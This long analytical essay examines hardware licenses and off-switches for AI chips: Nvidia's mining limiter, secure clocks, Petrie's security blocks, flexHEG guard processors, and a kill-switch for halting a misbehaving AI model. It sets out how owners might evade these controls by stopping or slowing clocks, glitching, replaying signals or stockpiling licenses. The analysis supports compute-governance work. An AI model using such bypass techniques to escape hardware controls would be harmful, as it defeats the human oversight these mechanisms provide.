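A hacking group called Lapsus$ also tried to force Nvidia to remove the limiter. In February 2022, the group stole a large amount of data from Nvidia and threatened to publish it. Nvidia confirmed that the group had taken employees' passwords and some confidential information. The files the group released included two code-signing certificates with their private keys, which Nvidia had used to show that Windows software was its own. Other criminals soon used them to sign malware so that it appeared to come from Nvidia.

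### What the limiter's failures mean for a license check

Limiting mining was probably harder than checking a license, as Petrie noted. The limiter had to slow mining without slowing games, so a miner could look for a way to do the same calculations without triggering it. If a chip refuses all work without a license, its owner can't disguise forbidden work as permitted work, so the successes of NBMiner and NiceHash are fairly weak evidence against operating licenses that stop a chip completely. They would be stronger evidence against a license that restricted only some work, such as training large models, because the chip would again have to recognise a particular kind of work.

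The accidental release is more worrying, because it did not depend on any failure to recognise mining. Nvidia's driver, chip and firmware checked one another, but the faulty driver was an official one and passed. Secure boot would likewise accept licensing firmware if a chipmaker signed a test version with the license check switched off and published it by mistake. A chipmaker can reduce the risk by signing test versions with a separate key that chips on sale do not accept. It would have to do this every time, over years of updates, and the limiter's first serious failure came within weeks.

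The stolen certificates are less direct evidence, because they were for Windows software. A thief could not have used them to sign firmware for Nvidia's chips, which check for a different key. A chipmaker can also protect its firmware key more strictly, for example by keeping it in a device that signs files without revealing the key. Still, the theft shows that a criminal group could obtain some of a leading AI chipmaker's signing keys. A foreign intelligence service would have more money and patience, and stronger reasons to pursue the firmware key.

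Both certificates had expired before the theft, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because its rules made an exception for older certificates. An expiry date on an operating license would be just as ineffective if the chip did not enforce it.

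## Licenses that expire on a date, and the clock they depend on

An expiry date stops stockpiled licenses from working after that date, without the issuer having to find the spare files or ask for a report on which ones the chip has used. The chip can enforce the date only if it keeps the correct time itself, which is why O'Gara and colleagues want AI chips to have real-time clocks.

Keeping accurate time is difficult on a device that may spend weeks without power while held by someone who wants to falsify its clock.

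### How a chip keeps time while it is off

Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal. Watches and computer clocks commonly use a crystal that vibrates 32,768 times a second, and a small circuit adds one second each time the count reaches that number. The crystal and the circuit use so little power that a coin-sized battery can run them for years while the rest of the machine is off.

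Ordinary errors in such a clock hardly matter for licensing. NTP, the protocol most computers use to set their clocks, allows a drift of 15 parts per million, or 1.3 seconds a day (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, 2025). At that rate, a clock that spent 92 days in a warehouse would be about two minutes off.

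A processor's own counters, by contrast, count cycles from when the power comes on, and software then works out the date with help from the network, according to *SoK* (2025), Nasrullah and Anwar's survey of clock security. A chip with no battery can only save the date to permanent memory from time to time and continue from the saved date when the power returns.

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers, works in this way. Its specification, Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), defines five values:

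- *Time* is the number of milliseconds since the timing circuit last gained power. It returns to zero when that circuit loses power.
- *Clock* is a running total that software can move forward but not back. The TPM saves it at intervals and resumes from the saved value.
- *resetCount* is the number of times the TPM has started afresh.
- *restartCount* covers milder interruptions, such as a computer resuming after it was suspended.
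- *Safe* is a flag that goes off after a sudden loss of power, as a warning that Clock may be repeating values it has already reported.

These values show the order of events but not how long the TPM was off. After ten days in a crate, it reports nearly the same Clock value as it would after ten minutes. The counts show that it has restarted, and anything it signed before the journey has an earlier time than anything it signs afterwards. Software has to get the missing ten days from another source. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the manual page for a program that reads these values, describes Clock as how long the TPM has had power since someone last cleared it. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a newer edition of the specification from March 2026, so the latest TPMs may differ in detail.

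### A seven-day license on a ten-day journey

Suppose the issuer signs a license on June 1 that expires on June 8. Workers load it and unplug the chip the same day, and a truck delivers the chip to its new site on June 11. How long somebody could run the chip on the way depends on its clock:

| Clock | Longest running time during the journey | Could the license still be valid on June 11? |
|---|---|---|
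| Accurate, with a battery | 7 days, all before June 8 | No |
| Halts without power | 7 days, at any time | Yes, if some of the 7 days are unused |
| Halts, and returns to the last saved time after a sudden power cut | About 9.3 days | Yes |
| Has a battery but runs 32.5% slow | 10 days | Yes, for about 9 hours |

If the chip's clock stops without power and nobody uses the chip in transit, the clock still reads June 1 when the truck arrives, and the license has a full week left. The expiry date in effect limits how long the chip can run. Someone who unpacked the chip on June 9, after the license should have expired, could have used it until delivery.

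Even so, a date on a halting clock is better than a plain work limit, because spare licenses with the same date all expire together. If D is the latest expiry date on any license the owner holds, and T is the clock's reading when the chip loses power, the residual allowance is at most

R = min(A − U + kL, D − T)

The first term is the formula for a work limit, which gave 110 days in the earlier warehouse example with three spare licenses. If all the licenses expired on March 31 and the clock halted on March 1, the owner would have at most 30 days of use. An owner who already held licenses dated for April, May and June would have much more.

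This limit fails if the owner can make the clock repeat the same period. A TPM may go as long as 2²² milliseconds, about 70 minutes, between saves of its Clock value. If the power fails suddenly just before a save, Clock returns to the last saved value. The Trusted Computing Group warns that someone who has the machine could exploit this to effectively stop the clock, so that time-limited permissions never expire. If an AI chip's clock had the same weakness, its owner could run the chip for 65 minutes, cut the power, spend five minutes restarting, and repeat this for the whole journey. The chip would work for about 9.3 of the ten days with its clock stuck on June 1. Training programs regularly save their progress, so the interruptions would be a nuisance but not a serious obstacle.

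One remedy is for the chip to save the time more often. Another is for it to refuse to compute while the Safe flag is off. An owner who kept cutting the power would then gain nothing, because the flag comes back on only after the next save. However, an honest owner might have to wait 70 minutes after a power failure. The specification also suggests limiting restarts as well as time, for example by allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots.

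O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a counter could round itself up at each start. The TPM's designers rejected this for the TPM's own Clock, because repeated power failures would push Clock into the future and software could not set it back. That seems a smaller problem for a license clock, because a clock that runs ahead makes licenses expire early, and an honest owner can ask for a new license.

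### Slow clocks, clocks set back and false time

Cutting the power stops a clock. An owner might also slow it, set it back, or feed it a false time from outside. O'Gara and colleagues describe several components that could help, and the table compares what each can do.

| Problem | Counter that only rises | Second clock | Environmental sensors | Refusing to run when the time is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
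| Clock stops | Keeps the last saved date but cannot add the missing time | Helps only if it has its own power | Can detect the loss of power if a battery runs them | Works if the chip can tell that the clock stopped |
| Clock runs slow | No help, because a slow clock still rises | Shows a difference unless both clocks slow equally | May detect unusual temperature or voltage | Works once something else detects the change |
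| Clock is set back | Blocks any date before the last saved one | Shows the jump | Little help | Works if the chip detects the jump |
| False time arrives from outside | Blocks dates before the last saved one | Can show that a new time is implausible | No help | Works on forged messages, but may miss genuine ones that arrive late |

The TPM specification gives an idea of how slow a clock might run. It allows a TPM's oscillator to be wrong by 15% and lets software adjust the rate by up to 15% to correct it. Someone with the owner's authorization could combine the error and the adjustment to make the clock up to 32.5% fast or slow. At 67.5% of the proper speed, a seven-day license would last 10.4 days, slightly longer than the journey. A chip for licensing would not need to let its owner adjust the rate, but it would still be exposed to physical interference. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an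 attack in which someone with access to a device shines a laser on its quartz crystal, which changes the crystal's speed substantially and leaves no digital trace.

A second clock can detect such changes very well. Bettinger and colleagues had a program count how many simple instructions a processor core completed in about five milliseconds, as measured by the processor's time counter. The average over 10,000 runs was about 632,000 instructions, and after they removed two outliers, the counts varied by no more than ten. If someone slowed the time counter by 1%, the program would count over 6,000 extra instructions. This works only if the core runs at a fixed speed, so they suggest adding a check that does not depend on that speed. A designer would also have to make sure that the two clocks did not take their timing from the same crystal.

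Sensors could detect heat or an unusual supply voltage before it affected the clock much. O'Gara and colleagues propose that a chip continuously correct its clock for temperature and pressure, and perhaps delete its licensing keys if the sensors report something abnormal. The threshold for deleting keys would have to allow for ordinary freight conditions. Otherwise, two thousand chips in a container left in the sun could erase their keys, and the parties to an agreement would dispute whether anyone had tampered with them.

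Setting a clock back should be the easiest attack to prevent, because the chip can refuse any date earlier than the one it last saved. The exception is a reset the designers allowed. For example, a TPM's Clock returns to zero when a new owner clears the chip. Under the specification, this is harmless if the same action destroys whatever the time limit protected. On an AI chip, a reset that left expired licenses in place would make them valid again. The chip would have to reject all earlier licenses after a reset, or have no such reset.

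### Trusted time in protected processors

Software companies already face a similar problem when they run programs on machines that someone else controls. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the machine's operator cannot read or change a running program. The operator may still be able to falsify the time, which matters if the program handles anything that expires.

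Intel once provided a trusted clock for its version, called SGX. Intel wrote in a white paper that the clock was for enforcing time limits on offline machines that could not reach a time server, which is almost exactly what a dated license needs. Bettinger and colleagues report that the function has been deprecated since 2020. Intel removed the service that supplied the clock from all Linux systems and says the service does not exist on server hardware. Intel may have dropped the clock for commercial reasons, so its removal is not evidence that someone had broken it. Developers who need trusted time now have to get it elsewhere, and Intel says some cloud companies use a remote time source.

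Researchers have since tried to give SGX programs a reliable clock without Intel's help. One system, T3E, reads the time from a TPM and limits how often a program can use the same reading. If the operator holds back new readings, the program eventually stalls. This rule is fail-closed, meaning the program stops when it cannot confirm the time. Bettinger and colleagues point out that the limit is hard to set, since a low one may stop an honest user's program and a high one lets an attacker delay new readings. T3E is also subject to the TPM's possible 32.5% error.

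In another system, Triad, programs on several machines keep a common clock. A program cannot measure how long the operating system has interrupted it, so after an interruption it requests the time from the other programs, or from a remote time server if none of them can respond. To measure the speed of its local counter, a program requests that the server wait for a set period before replying, then counts the ticks until the reply arrives.

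Bettinger and colleagues built a public version of Triad and found that an attacker could slow its clock by interfering with this measurement. The messages are encrypted, but an attacker who controls the operating system can guess from their timing which requests asked for a long wait and delay those replies. The program then overestimates the number of ticks in a second, so its clock runs slow. In their version, the waits are zero and one second. If an attacker added a tenth of a second only to the one-second replies, the clock would run about 9% slow and a seven-day license would last 7.7 days.

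An attacker can also delay the short replies, which makes the clock run fast. Triad's programs accept any later time they receive from one another, so one compromised machine could push the clocks of honest machines arbitrarily far ahead. A saboteur could use this to make other people's licenses expire, and the damage would last if their clocks could not be turned back. Nobody could use it to prolong a license.

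*TriHaRd* (2025) proposes a more resilient protocol. It relies on earlier work to detect changes in a local counter's speed, and focuses its own tests on an attacker who makes one machine's counter jump forward and delays its messages. That priority seems sensible, since the instruction counts above suggest that a powered processor can detect local changes quite well.

Newer systems that protect a whole virtual machine protect the time better than SGX does. According to Bettinger and colleagues, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect it even from a hostile hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. This is encouraging for chips in a data center, where the main threat to the clock is software, but it helps little when a chip is in transit or storage, because the counters behind these features need power.

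### Time from a network or a satellite

After a journey, a chip could correct its clock by querying a time server. Anyone could impersonate the server, so the server has to sign its replies, and the chip has to reject old ones.

Roughtime, a protocol that Google introduced in 2016, handles both. The chip sends a nonce, and the server signs a reply that contains the nonce and the current time. The chip can use this reply to make the nonce for a second server, and so on. The resulting chain of replies proves the order in which the servers answered. If one server's time contradicts the others', the signed replies are evidence of the error.

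An attacker can still delay a genuine reply. A chip can limit the effect by timing the reply and rejecting it if it takes longer than, say, ten seconds. This requires an oscillator that runs at roughly the right speed for ten seconds, which is much easier than keeping the date for ten days. *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (2017) proves more general conditions under which messages in both directions can set a clock securely.

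A device that doesn't know the date may have trouble checking who signed a time server's reply, because internet servers usually prove their identity with certificates that expire. *G-SINC* (2022) mentions this circular dependency and a protocol that avoids it by having a third party do the check. An AI chip could avoid it by permanently storing the time servers' public keys, as it already does with the license issuer's key.

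Satellite time would suit a site that forbids outgoing connections, because the chip's owner needs only to receive a signal. However, ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake. Nasrullah and Anwar note that an attacker with a single antenna can record a signal and replay it late, as long as the replay is stronger than the real signal. Someone with access to the receiver can unplug its antenna and connect a cheap signal generator instead.

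In discussing how to check where chips are, O'Gara and colleagues mention two services that may be harder to fake: a commercial service called Satellite Time and Location, and OSNMA, the authentication service of Galileo, the European satellite navigation system. Galileo sends a code with its data and, a little later, publishes the key for checking that code. A forger doesn't have the key in time to make a valid code, but anyone can make one once the key is public, so the receiver must already know roughly what time it is.

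A chip whose clock has halted does not meet this condition. In the example, someone could record Galileo's signals on June 2 and play them to the chip on June 9. The chip would accept them because the codes and keys would be genuine and the date would be later than its saved date of June 1. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that satellite methods may need a secure clock near the chip to prevent such replays. The chip would also need an antenna with a usable signal, which is unlikely inside a crate.

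### An expiry date or a fresh license

A chip that can get trustworthy time after a journey could just as easily get a fresh license. In both cases it sends a nonce, waits for a signed reply and checks the signature with a stored public key. Jesus G. of Intel customer support quoted a similar argument from a programmers' discussion, that an SGX program that can securely contact a trusted time server can get a trusted counter in the same way.

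For chips in transit, a fresh license is better than a time server. A time server gives the chip only the date, and the chip then runs if any of its licenses is still valid. An issuer of fresh licenses can withhold one when the chip should be in a truck. It can also change its decision between requests, whereas it cannot shorten a license it has already signed.

Expiration dates have some advantages even when chips have a connection. The issuer could sign licenses once a month and keep its private key offline the rest of the time, while chips checked the date with several independent time servers. A fault at the issuer would then be less likely to stop a data center's work. This mainly benefits approved customers, because chips in storage don't need to start.

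An expiry date adds the most protection when the chip has no connection, because the chip must then check without outside help whether an old license is still valid. The clock is also hardest to trust then, since the owner may have weeks to tamper with it. A fail-closed rule, under which a chip without a battery refuses to run after losing power until it receives the time from outside, doesn't solve this. The chip would need a connection again, and the issuer could use that connection to send a license instead.

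With a battery, the chip could keep the date during the journey and cancel all its licenses if the clock were interrupted. The owner would then have to slow the clock without setting off the sensors, or attack the circuit itself. How hard that would be depends largely on the enclosure around the clock and its battery.

The issuer can avoid much of the problem by making every license expire before the chip leaves the old site, where it has power, inspectors are present and the clock is easy to check. If all the licenses end at noon on June 1, the chip saves a later time, and workers unplug it at one o'clock, then D − T is negative and the residual allowance is zero. Stopping or slowing the clock afterwards doesn't help the owner, because the saved time is already past the expiry time. Similarly, the TPM specification notes that someone who takes possession of a machine may be able to prolong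 permissions that are still valid but cannot recover expired ones.

The inspectors would need a signed report of the chip's saved time, and the issuer would have to be sure it had signed no license with a later expiry date. The chip would lose perhaps an hour of work. Its owner could then run it in transit only by resetting the clock, forging a license or bypassing the check.

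## An off-switch spread through the chip: the 2025 design

Petrie published a second design in September 2025, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The chip needs new permission each time it starts, so it does not have to track the date. The license check also moves from the firmware into the chip's circuits. In the 2024 design, an attacker who defeated one check could use the whole chip. The new design has thousands of checks, each in a small circuit called a security block, which controls an operation that the chip needs.

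### What each block does

Every security block has its own random number generator, signature checker and meter. It works as follows:

1. When the chip receives power, the block's usage allowance is zero and the block does not perform its operation.
2. The block generates a nonce.
3. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the issuer.
4. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for each nonce.
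5. The owner loads the licenses, and the chip passes each one to its block.
6. The block checks that the signature is genuine and that the license is for its current nonce. If so, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
7. The allowance falls by one each time the block performs its operation. At zero the block stops until it receives another license.

The operation can be very simple. Some blocks might add numbers, and another might be a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the switch stops, data no longer reaches the correct part of the chip and the results are wrong.

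The owner could tamper with the processor that collects the nonces, or with the connection to the issuer. That might stop valid licenses from arriving, but it would not make a block accept an invalid one, so these parts need much less protection than the blocks.

The manufacturer builds the issuer's public key into the wiring of each block, so someone who steals the firmware signing key can no longer replace the public key. The issuer cannot replace it on existing chips either, even if someone steals the matching private key.

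### A chip that stops when no message arrives

Every block starts at zero, so the design is a dead man's switch, and hiding or shielding the chip only makes renewal harder.

In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed the opposite kind of switch, in which the chip runs until a trusted external monitor sends a 64-byte message to stop or slow it. The chip checks the message with a stored secret key and uses a counter to reject old messages. Forzani wrote the circuit in a hardware description language and tested it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. He estimated that it would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area and take about 1,376 clock cycles to check a message, or under a microsecond at 1.7 GHz.

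Forzani designed his switch to stop a misbehaving AI model in a working data center. It acts almost at once, whereas Petrie's blocks might keep running for a day on their remaining allowance. But it would not help with a chip in a warehouse, because the holder could block the message.

### What remains after the power goes off

When workers unplug a chip of Petrie's design, every block loses its allowance, and any licenses the owner has kept are for old nonces. With this design, the chip in the earlier example would have no residual allowance instead of 110 days.

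Each block also counts operations rather than time, so there is no clock to slow down or set back. What Petrie calls a daily license permits about a day of work at full speed, and an idle chip keeps its allowance as long as it stays switched on. Someone who kept a server running on batteries in a truck could use whatever remained, and perhaps one more license per block if they had held back replies to the current nonces. With daily licenses, that would allow at most about two days of work at full speed. An inspector could rule this out by watching workers disconnect the power.

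An old license would work again only if a block happened to repeat a nonce. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values. In a footnote, he estimates how many licenses an issuer might sign over five years for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licenses per block per day:

10⁶ × 10³ × 2 × 5 × 365 ≈ 3.65 × 10¹²

The footnote gives 36 × 10¹², ten times too many. The error does not affect his conclusion, because with the corrected total, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier license is about 1 in 10²⁶. Even if an attacker had collected all those licenses and could make one block produce a million nonces a second for a year, the chance of a match would be about one in three trillion.

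This assumes that the nonces are properly random. Petrie's generator uses a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with slightly irregular timing, which needs only about 70 transistors. An attacker might try to make its output predictable. If only 20 of the 128 bits varied, there would be about a million possible nonces, and an owner of 2,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each could collect licenses for nearly all of them in one renewal. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block, so that one good source is enough. The issuer could also look for repeated nonces, since a working generator should almost never repeat itself.

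### The size of thousands of blocks

The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a published version with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. His paper sometimes assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and sometimes 10,000, which makes a considerable difference to some of the figures:

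| | 1,000 blocks per chip | 10,000 blocks per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the blocks | 40 million | 400 million |
| Share of an H100's 80 billion transistors | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Size of the nonces in one request | 16 kB | 160 kB |
| Licenses for a million chips over five years | 3.65 × 10¹² | 3.65 × 10¹³ |

Petrie's area estimate of about 0.5% is for 10,000 blocks, but his estimate that each request would send out about 10 kB is closer to the figure for 1,000 blocks. The number of licenses in his footnote would be right for 10,000 blocks, which may explain the error.

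Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against physical attack takes up a good deal of space. Petrie's main design does not need the protection that stops secret keys from leaking through a chip's power use or radio emissions, because its blocks store only a public key. The blocks would still need circuits to detect tampering, but there is room for them. Even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5% of an H100.

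### Why an attacker must defeat most of the blocks

Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. He mainly has in mind a secret project with expert engineers and a billion dollars but no state behind it, which could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. More ambitiously, he would like the design to withstand a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds. The blocks must also not give anyone else a way to disable approved chips, steal data or alter results.

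In computer security, a defender usually has to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie tries to reverse this, so that an attacker who defeats one block gains very little because the other blocks still prevent the chip from working properly. He writes in one place that an attacker must get past every block, and in another that the attacker would have to disable most of them. The number required depends on how much useful work a partly blocked chip can do.

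Glitching attacks briefly disturb a circuit's voltage or shine a laser on it to make it skip a check, and they often fail. Even if someone could reliably glitch a block in one minute, a chip with 10,000 blocks would take a week, and the next loss of power would reset every allowance to zero. Petrie would vary the timing of the checks between blocks so that a single disturbance could not affect them all.

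An attacker with specialised equipment might instead alter the circuits permanently. The parts of the most advanced chips are too small for most common editing tools to target accurately. Petrie would also place the security transistors next to those that do useful work, so that a slight editing mistake could ruin the chip.

The attacker might avoid the blocks by running only programs that don't use the operations the blocks control. The simulations in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* suggest that this needs attention. They restricted different parts of an Nvidia A100 while it ran language models. Reducing a large shared memory, the L2 cache, to an eighth of its size slowed the processing of prompts by up to 80% but had almost no effect on the writing of answers. Making the same cache slower to respond had roughly the opposite effect. The simulations restricted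 these parts without shutting them off, but they show that some AI work can continue almost normally when a resource is scarce. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path data could take.

If all 10,000 blocks shared a design flaw, an attacker who found a way to make one accept a forged signature could use it on the rest. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different methods of checking permission. Some should resist future quantum computers, and ideally some should use no cryptography.

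Ansari worries more about a state inserting a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run, than about a state attacking individual chips. He thinks altering thousands of chips one by one would be uneconomic. Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. That should catch a change made to all of them, but if someone had altered only 1% of a batch, a random sample of 100 would include no altered chips more than a third of the time.

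Petrie's target of 10,000 chips also allows smaller losses. Inspectors who had to account for every chip in a shipment would consider even 300 unlocked chips a serious failure.

### Tying a license to a particular chip

In the main design, a nonce is only a random number and does not identify the chip that produced it. This matters when the issuer wants to license some chips but not others.

Suppose an owner has 8,000 chips at an approved site and 2,000 in a warehouse. The owner unpacks some of the stored chips, switches them on, and sends their nonces to the issuer along with those from the approved site. The issuer cannot tell the two sets of nonces apart. If it signs them all, the licenses will work on the warehouse chips.

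The issuer could limit how many nonces it signs for this owner. If it signed only enough for 8,000 chips, the owner would have to leave an approved chip idle for every stored chip it ran. But chips sometimes restart and need extra licenses. If the issuer allowed 5% more to cover this, the owner might use the surplus to run 400 chips in the warehouse. A limit also wouldn't control where chips run, which is what an agreement to move them to monitored sites covers.

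Adding a device ID to the request would not be enough, because the owner could attach an approved chip's ID to nonces from a stored one. The issuer needs an authenticated identity that the owner cannot reuse for another chip. There are two ways to provide one.

The first is for the chip to sign its nonces with a private key, as in attestation. The chip would again depend on one secret in one place, the kind of weakness Petrie wanted to avoid by spreading out the blocks. An attacker who extracted the key from an approved chip could use it to sign nonces from a stored chip. The issuer could reduce the damage by granting each key only enough licenses for one chip, so ten stolen keys would unlock about ten chips.

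The second is to make each license valid only for a named chip or block, as in the Petrie design of 2024. False information in the request then gains the owner nothing, because a license made out to an approved chip fails on a stored one. The main 2025 design cannot do this, since its wiring is the same in every chip. Each chip would need some memory that the manufacturer writes individually. Three alternative blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* have such memory:

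| Type of block | Does a license work on only one block? | Can the owner save licenses for after a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Main design, with a random nonce | No | No |
| Block ID and license counter | Yes | Yes, if the issuer signs them in advance |
| Random nonce and an individual secret key | Yes, if every block has a different key | No |
| Random nonce and a long stored secret | Yes, if every block has a different secret | No |

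Petrie proposed the block with an ID and a counter for cases where designers do not trust the random number generator. Its nonce consists of the ID followed by the number of the next license. Every nonce is unique, but the owner can predict it. If a block has used 37 licenses, the owner can request number 38, falsely report using it, and request number 39. Both would still work months later. This type of block therefore identifies the chip but again lets the owner stockpile licenses.

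A chip with blocks of both this type and the main type would avoid the problem. Saved licenses would fail on the blocks with random nonces, and another chip's licenses would fail on the blocks with IDs. The chip would need enough blocks of each type that it could not work if either type were disabled. Alternatively, each block could combine its ID with a random nonce and require the issuer to sign both. A 40-bit ID would be long enough for 100 million chips with 10,000 blocks each.

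In the version with individual keys, each block shares a secret 256-bit number with the issuer. The issuer uses this number to answer the block's random nonce, and the answer works only for that block. For 2,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the issuer would have to protect 20 million secret keys. The chips would contain secrets too, so Ansari's concern about the cost of preventing leaks applies here.

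The last type uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows. A license contains the 50 bits that the nonce selects, so every license reveals some of the secret. Petrie estimates that after 100 licenses, an attacker would know at most half of the secret and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge another license, which would take about a year at one guess per second. This estimate seems too optimistic if the block produces new nonces on request. An attacker could keep requesting nonces until one selected mostly known bits, and on the same assumptions would probably succeed within hours. To prevent this, the block would have to limit new nonces as well as guesses.

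Chip designers have combined identity and remote unlocking before, to stop factories from selling unauthorized copies of their chips. *COMA* (2019) describes earlier systems that gave each chip a different unlocking key, based on tiny manufacturing differences, and criticizes them because a chip's key never changed. A fixed key would be a poor operating license, because an owner who had received it once could use it again after the issuer stopped renewing the license.

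### Costs, and progress by 2026

Chipmakers have to build the blocks in during manufacture, so nobody can add them to the H100s and other chips already in use. Petrie expects design and manufacture to take years, and the replacement of older chips to take longer. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the blocks would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. States that gathered their chips before then would mostly be moving chips without security blocks.

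The requests could also be a problem for data centers that keep their machines offline for security. Even 10 kB is enough to hold passwords or encryption keys, and random nonces look much like encrypted data, so security staff would find it hard to confirm that an outgoing file contained only nonces. The issuer would also have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second to renew a million chips with 1,000 blocks each twice a day.

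Another drawback is that a defective block could stop an approved chip. If one block in a million were stuck locked by a defect, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would be affected. Petrie points out that chipmakers already manage this risk for the many other standard circuits in a chip. They could also let a chip work with a few defective blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat. A lost connection would also stop approved chips once their allowance ran out, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days.

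Nobody appears to have published a test of these blocks in a working AI chip. In April 2026, Ansari put hardware off-switches in the same "requires R&D" category as hardware-enforced licensing. Petrie's profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists building off-switches for AI chips among his current projects at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* also cites a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos called *Security Block Architecture*, which suggests the design has developed beyond the original paper.

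## A separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie's 2025 off-switch spreads the license check over thousands of small circuits, so an attacker has to defeat most of them. Other designs put the check in one separate processor that only guards the AI chip. An attacker then has a single target, so the designers protect that processor heavily, in some versions with a sealed case that disables the chip if someone opens it.

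CNAS proposed a guard of this kind, called a security module, in January 2024. A more ambitious version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, first appeared that August in an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The same four researchers revised it in April 2025 in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A flexHEG could enforce many rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and an operating license is one of the simplest.

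### Where the guard sits and what it can block

Every high-performance data center chip would contain CNAS's module, which would block the chip from operating unless it had current firmware and software and, where the rules required one, a current license for that particular chip. CNAS (2024) gave Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a reliable example of hardware that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems. But Apple's module protects owners, for instance by deterring theft, whereas a licensing module must also withstand attacks by the owner.

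The flexHEG guard, which the 2025 reports call a guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version called an interlock, in which all data and instructions have to pass through the guard to reach the chip. The guard can read, encrypt or stop this traffic. The interim report also suggests the guard could restrict the chip's power.

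To enforce a license, the guard only needs to measure time with its own clock or count its own cycles, then stop the traffic when the license runs out. It doesn't have to rely on anything the AI chip reports about itself. Checking how somebody trained a model requires much more, because the guard would ideally also see the contents of the chip's memory and its usage counters.

A separate guard is also easier for rival states to inspect. A chipmaker may refuse to publish the design of its AI chip, but it could use a small guard with a public design. Petrie and colleagues suggest going further by running the same program on three guards from different manufacturers and deciding by majority vote.

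The disadvantage is that somebody might obtain AI chips before the manufacturer adds the guards, or remove the guards later. The interim report mentions pairing each chip with its guard as a remedy, so that the chip cannot work without the guard. Pairing matters particularly for guards added to existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne favor starting with the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the wider data center network, because other companies can make a replacement. In a warehouse, though, someone could probably remove the controller and run the chips within a single server, which does not need the wider network. Pairing or a sealed enclosure would have to prevent this.

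### Updates every three months

Under the 2024 firmware design, an owner could keep using a faulty release indefinitely by never updating the chip. A guard can set a deadline. In the flexHEG design, each license states the oldest firmware version that the guard may use, and the guard blocks the chip if:

- the chip has operated for too long without a new license, or
- the license requires newer firmware than the guard has.

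Petrie and colleagues give the example of a guard that has to install an update about every three months. Suppose the manufacturer publishes a repair on September 1, and every license issued from then on requires it. An owner who renewed on August 31 could keep the old firmware until the end of November. If the deadlines for 2,000 chips were spread evenly over 90 days, about 670 would need the repair within the first 30 days, and the rest within the next 60.

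As with the firmware design, an owner who already has a working bypass can ignore the deadline, so forced updates are most useful for fixing flaws before anyone exploits them.

However, a chip renewed the day before a journey could run for nearly three months even if the issuer withheld further licenses. A shorter interval would reduce this period but give operators more work. For sites that keep their machines offline, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that licenses could come in without any risk of data leaving by the same route. This would not work for Petrie's security blocks, because they have to send out nonces before each renewal.

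An update can change the interval, so the parties to an agreement could shorten it before moving chips. They would need to confirm that every chip had installed the new setting. They would also want the guard to measure the interval with a clock, because a cycle count does not advance while a chip is in a crate. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports to detect owners who save up running time, but a chip in a crate is supposed to be idle, so its report would look normal.

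Forced updates also raise the political worry that whoever controls them could impose stricter and stricter rules. The flexHEG reports suggest a permanent fallback that would let an owner who rejected an update return to a basic set of rules, perhaps one that only limits how many chips can work together. This fallback would undo the license requirement for stored chips, because somebody could unpack them and run them in small groups without a license. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback version without the users' cooperation. An agreement that relied on withholding licenses would have to leave the fallback out.

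### Detecting and responding to tampering

An attacker with enough time and equipment might bypass even a well-designed guard, for example by cutting its connection to the AI chip. The flexHEG design therefore seals the guard, the AI chip and its memory in one enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection, which would have different effects on a chip in storage:

| Protection | What it means | Effect on a stored chip |
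|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | An inspector can quickly and cheaply see that an attack has happened | Reveals the attack at the next inspection but does not prevent use |
| Tamper-resistant | An attack costs more than some attackers can afford, but not all | Prevents use only by those attackers |
| Tamper-responsive | The device detects an attack and reacts, for example by erasing keys | Can prevent use if the sensors and the response both work |
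| Tamper-proof | No relevant attacker has the ability and budget to succeed | Prevents use |

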